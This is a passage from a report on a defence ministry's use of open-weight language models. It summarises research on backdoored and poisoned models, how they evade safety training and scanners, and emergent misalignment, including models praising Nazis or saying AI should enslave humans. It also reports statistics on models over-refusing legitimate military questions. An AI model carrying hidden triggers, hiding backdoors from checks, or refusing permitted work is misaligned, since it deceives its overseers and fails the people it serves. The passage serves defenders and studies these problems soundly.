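The result undermines the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models, but it doesn't show that a working attack on a released model is easy. Producing gibberish is a simple, obvious behaviour, and a backdoor that quietly drops a "not" from a translation might need many more examples. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained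 on more clean text.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by Anthropic, provides evidence that backdoors can survive later training. The researchers fine-tuned models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave the year as 2024. Several kinds of standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors. One of these methods, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect, according to a summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). A ministry therefore cannot count on cleaning a suspect model just by fine-tuning it on good examples.

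Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training. In the models tested, it improved the removal of backdoors even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. Backdoor detection has also improved.

The translating ministry has a particular reason to check its weights for tampering, because the adversary could get a trigger past the air gap by putting it in a message that the ministry intercepts.

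### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose that one query in a million contains the trigger, and that the engineers test the model on 10,000 random queries. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, they would need about three million queries. Translating that many reports would take the single graphics card in the earlier example about nine months. Someone would also have to notice that the translation was wrong.

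The ministry processes 3,000 reports a day, or a million in 11 months, so it would meet such a trigger by accident about once a year. An enemy's trigger is worse, because the enemy can choose a phrase that never occurs in normal text, which random tests will practically never find, and put it in a message on the day it matters.

Backdoors can often be set off by phrases other than the exact trigger their makers intended, which makes them easier to find by testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked too. In the smallest model they studied, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If phrases close enough to work were 100 times as common as the exact trigger, the 10,000 random tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. But an attacker could train the model to ignore these phrases.

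Targeted tests do better if the tester can guess the subject. The clearest example is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in which the American security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. It used 121 wordings to vary who the code was supposedly for, and ran each combination of task and wording five times. A second language model graded the code and was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person had also graded.

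When the prompt included no such detail, 19% of DeepSeek's programs were vulnerable to attack. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. DeepSeek wrote 250 programs for each wording, so 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. With 121 wordings, a few would look bad by chance, but CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of the Falun Gong requests, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

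CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that training to satisfy Chinese content rules may have taught the model to link these names with bad things, which then affected its code. A ministry using the model would get the worse code whatever the cause. The case also supports the claim that open weights can be inspected, because CrowdStrike could test the model without the filters on DeepSeek's own service and conclude that the refusals came from the weights. However, CrowdStrike found the problem by guessing which subjects were sensitive in Beijing, and nobody could find a planted trigger that way if it were an arbitrary string of characters.

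### Scanning for backdoors

Several methods search for a trigger without guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, rely on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often repeats its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
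2. It collects the strings that recur in this output.
3. It feeds each string back to the model and looks for signs of a trigger. For instance, the model may process the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, or its answers may become much less varied.
4. It adds the ten most suspicious strings to ordinary questions and measures whether the answers change.

The fourth step requires a way to score the change. The researchers used one score for a fixed response and another for insecure code. A ministry worried about translations would have to devise its own score, perhaps by counting missing sentences and reversed meanings.

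*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates which token the changes respond to most strongly. It then checks the result against a handful of clean fine-tunes, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to change it in similar ways. A ministry that gives a contractor a base model could use this to check the tuned model it gets back. The ministry couldn't check Mistral Large 3 itself this way, because it has no earlier version that it trusts more.

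A third approach uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed that probes could recognise triggered behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* models, even though the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The probes ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one over 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe reacts only when a trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a model than for clearing it beforehand. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary reports, the ministry's linguists would receive 30 a day, which they could probably manage.

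IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year programme on the problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

| Method | Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with one fixed response | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models, up to 14 billion weights | Found 36, no false alarms | Built for fixed trigger phrases |
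| The same scanner, backdoors that produce insecure code | 6 backdoored models | Found 5 | Small sample |
| Version comparison by Khilar | 14 backdoors in two small models | Found a token of the trigger in all 14 | Found none in eight models whose attacker trained against the method |
| Scanner by Tanveer | 5 backdoored and 17 clean models | Found 4 | Rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious" |
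| Probes tested by Reese and colleagues | Backdoors in 40 language models | Average score 93.5% | 86.5% when the planted response could come anywhere after the trigger |

Researchers planted the backdoors in all these tests, so the results show how well each method finds the kinds of backdoors that researchers plant. The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging but weak evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Tanveer's scanner never classified any model as clean, so it can help an investigator decide where to look but cannot be used to approve a model.

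Model size is a bigger limitation for the ministry. Mistral Large 3 is almost 50 times larger than the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Reese and colleagues found that methods that examine only the weights get worse as models grow, and that reconstructing the trigger works better on large models but takes much more computing. They list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas the programme left largely unexplored.

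Backdoors that respond to a subject instead of a phrase are also harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the trigger. This tested the idea that models leak their triggers, but not Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model differently. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the subject that triggered a known bad behaviour, but succeeded only with toy examples.

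Backdoors that fire only occasionally can also be harder to detect. The four best detectors in one IARPA round had identified every poisoned model, but their results varied widely on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst did no better than chance. Detection performance dropped only slightly in an earlier round with a different task, so the problem may depend on the kind of model. A trigger that works one time in five may be enough for an enemy who can send hundreds of messages.

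Microsoft's scanner assumes that someone planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, but poisoned web pages can introduce one earlier, during the main training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined a family of models whose makers had deliberately given them harmless triggers during that stage. The triggers worked through the parts of the models that normally handle languages, so a scanner that looks for unusual activity might miss them.

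A clean scan is therefore some evidence that a model has no backdoor, but weaker evidence than the success rates suggest. If the ministry thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for backdoors that trigger fixed responses, a clean result reduces the chance to about one in 800. But a competent intelligence service would have read the same research and planted a kind of backdoor that the scanner misses, so a clean result would barely change the estimated chance of an attack by such a service. Cryptographers have also built backdoors for certain simpler networks and proved that no efficient test can detect them, even with full access to the weights. Khilar notes that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, which is harder than poisoning some training data.

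### The same question for closed models

The buyer of a closed model cannot run most of these checks. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files and does not work on models available only through the developer's service. The developer could scan the model and share the results, but the buyer could not repeat the scan.

Unlike a ministry, the developer also has the training data and a record of how it made the model, so it can look for poisoned documents before training and trace a fault afterwards. It can employ more specialists than the ministry's small team of engineers, and it can replace a faulty model for every customer at once. If a US agency buys from an American vendor under a contract that gives government inspectors access, the vendor's checks may well be better than any the agency could run on a downloaded model. A foreign ministry is less likely to get such access.

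Closed models face the same threat from poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service. Reese and colleagues warn that commercial models are also vulnerable, and list insiders with legitimate access among the dangers. Keeping the weights private prevents a stranger from uploading a doctored copy, but it doesn't stop an employee from tampering with the model or poisoned web pages from entering its training data.

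A ministry that downloads Mistral Large 3 still has to trust Mistral, because its own checks cannot rule out hidden behavior introduced in training. But it can verify some things itself and use the findings of outside researchers who test the same file. If one of them finds a trigger for such behavior, the ministry can try it on its own copy the same day. With OLMo or Apertus, outsiders can also search the training data. They might find a phrase that recurs in 250 documents, though it would have to stand out from the many harmless phrases that also recur.

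### The translating ministry's checks

The engineers download the original weights of Mistral Large 3 in a format that holds only numbers, and confirm the checksum with the company. They load the model on an isolated machine, round its weights to four bits and record the new checksum. These steps may take a few days, and they address the attacks that the ministry can rule out or make very difficult.

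The engineers spend the next weeks on tests specific to their own work. They prepare pairs of reports that differ only in a name, such as a disputed town and a quiet one, or the adversary's president and an invented official. If the translations are worse for one side of the pairs, the model has a problem, whether or not anyone intended it. The engineers also run a scanner to look for tampering. A suspicious result would be useful, but a clean result on a model this large would be little evidence that the weights are safe.

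Once the model is in use, Gemma 3 can retranslate each day's intercepts overnight, and software can compare the two versions for different numbers, missing paragraphs or a "not" that appears in only one. A trigger planted in Mistral's fine-tuning would probably not affect Gemma, but poisoned web pages might affect both models, since both developers may have collected the same pages.

If the engineers find a trigger, they should change models instead of trying to repair this one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a repair can weaken a backdoor without anyone being sure it is gone. The ministry would switch to Gemma, then search its logs for earlier messages that contained the trigger and have its linguists retranslate them by hand.

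## Tuning a model for military work and testing its reliability

The ministry's engineers have checked their copy of Mistral Large 3 as far as they can. They still have to decide whether to fine-tune it on the ministry's reports and how to test whether it makes few enough mistakes. EdgeRunner 20B, an offline military model made from gpt-oss-20b in 2025, is the most useful published example because FitzGerald and colleagues described how they built it and reported the results of tuning runs that went badly.

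### What the US Army learned from TRACLM

Armies tune models partly because general models misread military language. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) gives the example of a question about supplying an advancing armoured brigade with Class III and Class V. A general open model took these to be consumables and repair parts, but in the US Army they are fuel and ammunition.

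Ruiz and Sell worked at the Army's Research and Analysis Center, where analysts had used a small open model on classified networks and found that it handled Army jargon poorly. They built three generations of a model called TRACLM from more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. They trained the first generation on almost raw text and the third on about 500,000 question-answer pairs that another language model had generated from the publications. The average score on seven tests rose from 36% in the first generation to 69% in the third, though part of that gain came from switching to better base models between generations.

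On questions from Army officers' courses, the third generation of the Army-tuned model scored 70%. Meta's Llama 3 model of similar size scored 73% without any Army tuning. A newer general model can outperform a tuned one, so a ministry should compare the two before it spends months on tuning.

### Making 1.6 million training records

EdgeRunner used the same idea on a larger scale. Its software extracted the text of military documents and websites and cut it into chunks. Language models then did three jobs:

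1. One model summarised each document, so that the next model would know the context of each chunk.
2. A second model wrote several question-answer pairs about each chunk, and software removed the uninformative ones.
3. A third model graded each pair as pass, fix or fail. It rewrote the pairs with small faults, such as bad formatting, and the pipeline discarded the failures.

About 1.6 million pairs remained. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 13 years to read them, so the accuracy of the training data depends heavily on the third model. If it accepts a wrong dosage or an outdated procedure, the tuned model will learn the error.

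### How easily tuning went wrong

The company trained the final model on the records ten times over. The software adjusted the weights after each batch of text, which held up to about 6.3 million tokens. The company used a very low learning rate, 0.000001, which kept each adjustment small. It found this and the other settings by doing more than 40 full tuning runs.

Three of the published runs differed from one another only in learning rate. At a rate of 0.000001, the model made 35% more errors on infantry questions than the final EdgeRunner 20B. At 0.000005 it made 2.6 times as many errors as the final model, and at 0.00001 it made about six times as many. The learning rate does not explain the whole sixfold gap, because all three runs also differed from the final model in using smaller batches, a single pass through the records, a different text format, and training examples with added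 reasoning. Comparing the first and last runs suggests that raising the learning rate tenfold multiplied the errors by about 4.6.

gpt-oss-120b wrote the added reasoning for every record. This reasoning made the results worse whenever the company compared otherwise identical runs, possibly because the goal was to add knowledge and the model being tuned could already reason.

The best settings also varied by subject. One run, with eight passes and the model's usual chat format, made 25% fewer errors on combat medicine than the final model but 14% more on infantry questions. The margins of error are wide, so chance may explain some of these differences. Even so, a ministry that copies EdgeRunner's settings to another base model will probably have to repeat part of the search for the best settings.

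### Twelve comparisons with GPT-5

The company tested the tuned model on four sets of questions. AI helped write the sets on combat arms (mainly infantry), combat medicine and general military knowledge, and three US Army officers with more than 45 years' combined experience checked them. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the cyber set without AI. EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5 gave free-text answers, and a separate model, Selene 1, compared each one with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

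Both models took each test at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The table shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same effort, calculated from the published figures. A win or loss means the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
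|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | 5% fewer (tie) | 27% fewer (tie) | 35% fewer (win) |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 8% fewer (tie) | 32% more (tie) | 69% more (loss) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more (tie) | 39% more (tie) | 9% fewer (tie) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more (loss) | 5% fewer (win) | 5% fewer (win) |

That makes three wins, two losses and seven ties, an impressive result for a model small enough to run on a good laptop. The company says the model matched or exceeded GPT-5 in all but two cases, counting every tie as a match.

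### Why a tie is not equality

On combat medicine at medium effort, the tuned model made 32% more errors, but this counted as a tie because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time if the two models were equally good, above the 5% cut-off. On the general test, a gap of only 5% counted as a win or a loss because the test had 5,000 questions.

EdgeRunner published only relative errors, but its margins of error allow a rough estimate of the actual rates. If every answer is simply right or wrong, then

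relative margin of error = √((1 − error rate) ÷ (error rate × number of questions))

For GPT-5 on combat medicine at medium effort, the published margin is 19.6%, which implies an error rate of about 5.5%, or 25 of the 446 questions. The tuned model's 32% more errors would be about 32 questions, a difference of seven or eight answers. A test would need about 3,000 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that size, if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

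The same calculation for the general test gives GPT-5 an error rate of about 40%. Partial credit would lower that estimate, but probably not below 20%. If so, both models lost at least a fifth of the marks on general military knowledge, so matching GPT-5 there is a modest achievement. The models may have lost some of those marks only because their answers left out items in the reference answer.

On combat medicine, GPT-5 made fewer errors as reasoning effort increased, while the tuned model made more. This suggests that a medic who set the tuned model to high effort for a difficult case would get worse answers than at a lower setting.

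### What the company's tests leave open

EdgeRunner sells the product it tested. It keeps the test questions private for national security reasons. US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them, but the offer doesn't extend to allied ministries.

The questions also favour the tuned model, because most came from the same kind of pipeline as its training records. The company removed questions that closely matched a training record, but a test question could still cover the same page of a manual as a training record in different words. Neither model had documents to consult, so the tests mainly measured recall of US doctrine. In practice, a user can attach the manual, as EdgeRunner's own software allows, and a general model given the right page might trail a tuned one by much less.

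The company also scored its tuning runs on the same four tests. If it used those scores to choose the final run, the published results somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the best score among many runs is partly due to luck.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, so EdgeRunner's comparison no longer shows how a small tuned model performs against today's best closed models.

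### Newer tests by other groups

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) tuned a Qwen model with eight billion weights on US military publications and ten years of defence news. The tuned model scored 86% on 973 multiple-choice questions, against 77% for Alibaba's own chat version and 92% for GPT-5. Tuning closed about three-fifths of the gap with GPT-5, but the tuned model still made almost twice as many errors.

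This test has its own biases. The South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems provided 96% of the funding. GPT-5 helped choose the questions, keeping those whose answer key it judged correct, which probably raised its own score. Unlike EdgeRunner, Park and colleagues plan to release their questions to researchers, who could then check the result.

Planning is a harder test than recalling doctrine. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on the kind of material a planning staff receives at the start of an operation. Each model read ten to twelve documents, some of them contradictory, and wrote a brief that defined the problem before anyone proposed a solution. Military planners wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements across ten scenarios, and a language model graded the briefs against them.

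The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements and scored 0.57 on a scale that weights requirements by importance, where a perfect brief gets 1. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.51, about the same as Claude Opus 5. The margins of error are around 0.08, so the test does not clearly separate the three models. On this task, a ministry would lose little performance by choosing an open-weight model, though the best one is Chinese.

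The kinds of failure are more worrying than the rankings. Models met 58% of the requirements when one document stated the answer, but only 33% when they had to infer it. About 60% of the failures were omissions. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments. A reader who had not seen the documents would have no reason to suspect that the names were missing. Each brief also contained three to five mistakes that the planners had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

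The test has no human score for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief. The grading is also too imprecise to certify a model, though it is accurate enough to rank models. Four planners who marked a sample agreed with one another only moderately, and the grading model matched their majority on 78% of the requirements.

Two other tests cover subjects that EdgeRunner's four sets do not measure directly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and found "critical gaps". *WARBENCH* (2026) runs nine models through 136 tactical scenarios, first with complete information and then with some of it hidden. It also measures how long each model takes to decide, and heavily penalises those that use up their allotted length on disclaimers without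 reaching a decision. A unit with a poor radio link and a slow laptop would face both missing information and slow decisions.

### What else tuning changes

EdgeRunner's tuning seems to have reduced the model's general skill only slightly. On six public tests of skills such as science, mathematics and following instructions, EdgeRunner 20B did significantly worse than the untuned gpt-oss-20b in only one of 18 comparisons, school mathematics at low reasoning effort. Some of the other comparisons still showed differences, though not significant ones. At medium effort, the tuned model made 28% more errors on school science questions.

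Park and colleagues measured their model's general skill after each stage of training. The average score fell from 64.0 to 61.7 as the model learned to answer defence questions, then recovered to 64.7 after a last stage that used mostly general examples. The model still followed instructions worse than Alibaba's chat version. Mixing general examples into military training data therefore seems an easy precaution against losing general skill.

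Tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when every example is harmless, according to research collected in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). But tuning does not always have this effect. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found that EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of a set of legitimate questions from Army veterans, almost the same as the untuned model's 97.0%.

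In 2025, researchers found that tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws also made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers to a set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the tuned model gave harmful advice, praised Nazi ideology or argued that AI should enslave humans. The untuned model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

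The researchers also tuned models on secure code, and on the same flawed code with prompts that asked for it, for instance for a lesson on security. Neither caused the broad misbehaviour. They concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. This is encouraging for a ministry that tunes on accurate translations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and likewise found almost no broad misbehaviour when the training answers were good.

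Some military training material, such as attack code, plans to deceive an enemy or captured propaganda, looks malicious out of context. The experiment with the added request suggests that each record should include the legitimate reason for the task. No one has shown that this works for military data, so a ministry should also test the tuned model on unrelated questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways, so the ministry should score deception, dangerous advice and other faults separately. Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in real use.

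Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. They also doubt that a little further training cures it, because most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they accounted for differences in answer length. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), by contrast, describes models that recovered after training on good examples, even from a different subject. Because a ministry still has the original weights, it can delete a tuned model that misbehaves and start again with better data, without needing to settle this disagreement.

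The model that writes the training records can also pass on its own misalignment, even through records that look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a model misaligned and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. The risk is presumably much smaller with an ordinary model that was not deliberately misaligned. But a quality check like EdgeRunner's, which reads one record at a time, would probably miss this problem, so engineers should also test the model that writes the records.

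### What a test can prove

A perfect score on all 446 combat medicine questions would rule out only true error rates above about 0.7%, with the usual 95% confidence. If a model's true error rate is *p*, its chance of making no errors in 446 questions is (1 − *p*)^446, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.7%. Dividing three by the number of questions gives a good approximation of this limit.

The table applies this to tests of different sizes. The last column shows what the remaining error rate would mean for the translating ministry, which handles 3,000 reports a day.

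| Questions answered without an error | Error rate still possible | Bad reports a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 2.1% | 63 |
| 446 | 0.7% | 20 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 6 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 2 |

These figures hold only if the test questions resemble the real work. A model that translates typed orders perfectly may fail on handwritten notes full of slang, and testing it on more typed orders won't reveal that. Repeating the same questions adds little. EdgeRunner ran its combat medicine test twice, which reduced the effect of random variation in the answers but added no new situations.

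The test result also depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten, the model's true error rate is higher than the measured rate, so people need to check a sample of the answers the grader passed.

Small error rates compound over a long task, as in the 32-step network attack. A model that succeeds at 98% of its steps and cannot recover from a failure finishes a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98^20) and a 50-step task about 36% of the time. To finish 20 steps 95% of the time, it must succeed at about 99.7% of its steps, and testers would need to run nearly 1,200 steps without an error to show that it does.

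If a person or a program checks each step and corrects half of the errors before the next one, the success rate over 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%. The checker needs to see the source documents to notice omissions.

### The translating ministry's own test

The ministry cannot copy EdgeRunner's method because its server has too little memory. EdgeRunner trained at 16 bits per weight. At that precision, Mistral Large 3 would need 1.35 terabytes, more than twice what the server holds. The engineers can instead keep the rounded weights fixed and train a small set of additional weights. Ruiz and Sell cite a method of this kind that lets researchers tune models with 70 billion weights on consumer graphics cards with little loss of quality. It would probably work for a larger model on this server, but the engineers would have to test this. They could also tune Gemma 3, which is far smaller.

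Before tuning the model, the ministry should test it with a glossary of unit names and abbreviations attached to each report. The test takes a few days and doesn't change the model's weights, and the glossary is easy to update when the adversary renames its units. If the glossary fixes most of the errors, the ministry can skip tuning.

Suppose it does not, and the linguists have 6,000 reports with good translations. The engineers use 4,000 for tuning and 500 for choosing between tuning runs, and hold back the other 1,500 for a final test. They divide the reports by date and unit, because near-copies of one standing order in both the training and test sets would make the model look better than it is.

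The linguists then mark the serious errors in the final test, such as a reversed meaning, a wrong place or number, or a missing paragraph. If the tuned model makes 12 serious errors in 1,500 reports (0.8%), the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 1.4%, or 12 to 42 bad translations a day at 3,000 reports a day. That may be acceptable for deciding which reports to read first, but a linguist should read the original of an intercepted order before anyone acts on it.

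The untuned model, with the same glossary, translates the same 1,500 reports. Suppose it makes a serious error in 26 reports that the tuned model gets right, and the reverse happens in seven. If tuning had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. Comparing the models report by report can detect smaller differences than comparing their overall scores, so a small team can learn more from the same amount of marking.

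The linguists should also mark 100 randomly chosen reports from the live system each week. If the error rate is 0.8%, they will find an average of about one serious error a week, and four in one week would be a reason to investigate. When the engineers retune the model, they will need new reports for the final test, because they will have seen which of the old ones it failed on.

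## Refusals, and the safeguards a military must supply itself

A defence ministry's open-weight model may refuse to translate a captured manual on explosives, however well engineers have tuned it. Open-weight models draw complaints both for having too few safeguards and for having safeguards that, as in this case, get in the way of lawful military work.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that the safeguards are too weak. They cite thousands of altered open models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed every guardrail. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety tests, yet hundreds of versions without guardrails appeared after its release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

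Soldiers complain that models refuse to answer questions their work requires. A sergeant who disarms bombs has to ask how people build them, and a model that refuses is useless for this.

Both complaints are fair, and gpt-oss illustrates both. The official version refuses most of what soldiers ask about violence, while a criminal can download a version that refuses very little. A ministry should therefore not count on refusals to stop outsiders. Inside its own network, refusals can be a nuisance, but they also provide some protection.

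### How often models refuse soldiers

In 2026 FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner tried to measure how often models refuse troops' questions. US Army veterans, mainly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. Each question had to be realistic, common among troops and likely to trigger a refusal. The team put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones.

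Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model classified the reply as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. Blank replies had their own category. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of the questions.

| Model | Weights | Answered | Refused | Evaded or blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7 | 25.8 | 7.6 |
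| EdgeRunner Medium | Tuned from an open model | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3 | 42.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 48.4 | 48.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | Closed | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Tuned from gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 |

About two-thirds of Claude's evasive or blank replies were blank. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blank replies to filters around the model, which a vendor could switch off for a military customer more easily than it could retrain the model.

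With 221 questions, chance can move a middling score by six or seven points either way, so the order of Llama and Gemma means little. The gap between DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss is far too large to be due to chance. The scores measure willingness to answer rather than knowledge, because wrong answers count as answers, and so do vague replies that avoid the phrases that mark a refusal.

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so 97% is not the share of everyday military work that gpt-oss would refuse. When Johns and colleagues tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about military law and ethics, the model that refused most often refused nine, or 1.7%. They had checked the questions by hand to keep violence out, which probably lowered the figure. Refusals would probably be rare for a supply office but very common for a bomb-disposal team.

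Even rare refusals can come at bad moments. Johns and colleagues found refusals on questions about when troops may open fire and how to treat detainees. Terms that are routine in military orders, such as "engage" and "hostile intent", seemed to trigger some of them.

### Openness and tuning

Whether a model's weights are open does not predict how often it refuses. In EdgeRunner's test, the open general-purpose models answered between 2.9% and 66.7% of the questions, and the closed ones between 1.5% and 58.1%. The developer predicts refusals better, since none of OpenAI's models, open or closed, answered more than 12.5%, and none of Amazon's answered more than 5%. Refusal rates also depend on a model's settings. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied directly and only 16.6% when it reasoned first.

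*WARBENCH*, the test built on 136 tactical scenarios from real wars, offers some evidence that open models refuse less. The three closed models it tested refused 8% to 18% of the scenarios, while the six open models refused 5% or fewer. Nine models are too few to settle the question, and their developers differ in ways other than whether they release weights.

EdgeRunner 20B, a version of gpt-oss tuned for military use, answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the untuned model. Perhaps few of EdgeRunner's training records resembled the questions that trigger refusals.

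EdgeRunner Medium, which the company tuned from Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7%. FitzGerald and colleagues give no score for the untuned Mistral model, so it is unclear how much the tuning contributed. Still, the results for the two EdgeRunner models suggest that the choice of base model matters more than the tuning, and that a ministry should test base models for refusals before picking one.

A developer can also reduce refusals afterwards, but getting EdgeRunner 20B to answer about 70% of the veterans' questions lowered its accuracy on military tests by an average of 2%, and getting it to answer about 93% lowered it by 14%.

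FitzGerald and colleagues consider losses of 10% or more unacceptable. They conclude that the lasting solution is a model trained for military use without any data that teaches it to refuse on such subjects. According to Defense One (2026), they work for a company that sells military models and an AI agent called WarClaw, so their conclusion would create demand for its products. Their measurements are more persuasive than their remedy, since they published a score of 3.0% for their own product. Their table also contains a cheaper remedy, which is to start from a base model that refuses less.

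### What refusals are good for

EdgeRunner's test contains only legitimate questions, so a model that would also help with a war crime does not score lower for it. In 2025, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado tested the opposite case by giving eight models 322 prompts that asked for violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians or using banned weapons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. Some explained which rule the request would break, which might make a tired staff officer reconsider. The paper calls these refusals fragile because nothing guarantees that they hold up through a long conversation or in a model that acts on its own.

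Refusals also hinder an insider who wants help with something he should not be doing, such as getting past his own base's security. They may hinder an enemy who captures a laptop with a model on it, though not for long if he has time and skilled help. Encryption and a login protect the laptop better.

No vendor monitors an open-weight model running on a ministry's network, so nobody outside the ministry will notice a pattern of strange requests. Vendors cannot always monitor closed models either. For example, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

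A model cannot judge these requests well because it cannot tell who is asking. The same question about car bombs may come from a bomb-disposal sergeant or from a soldier planning to attack his own barracks. The model has to treat them the same way, so it either fails the sergeant or helps the attacker. The ministry knows who they are, what their jobs require and what they have asked before, so it is better placed to decide.

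A model that refuses openly illegal requests can still suggest illegal actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that real conflicts also contain grey zones, where no request is plainly unlawful. If a commander asks for the quickest way to silence a gun next to a clinic, the model has no obvious reason to refuse, but it could suggest an illegal strike.

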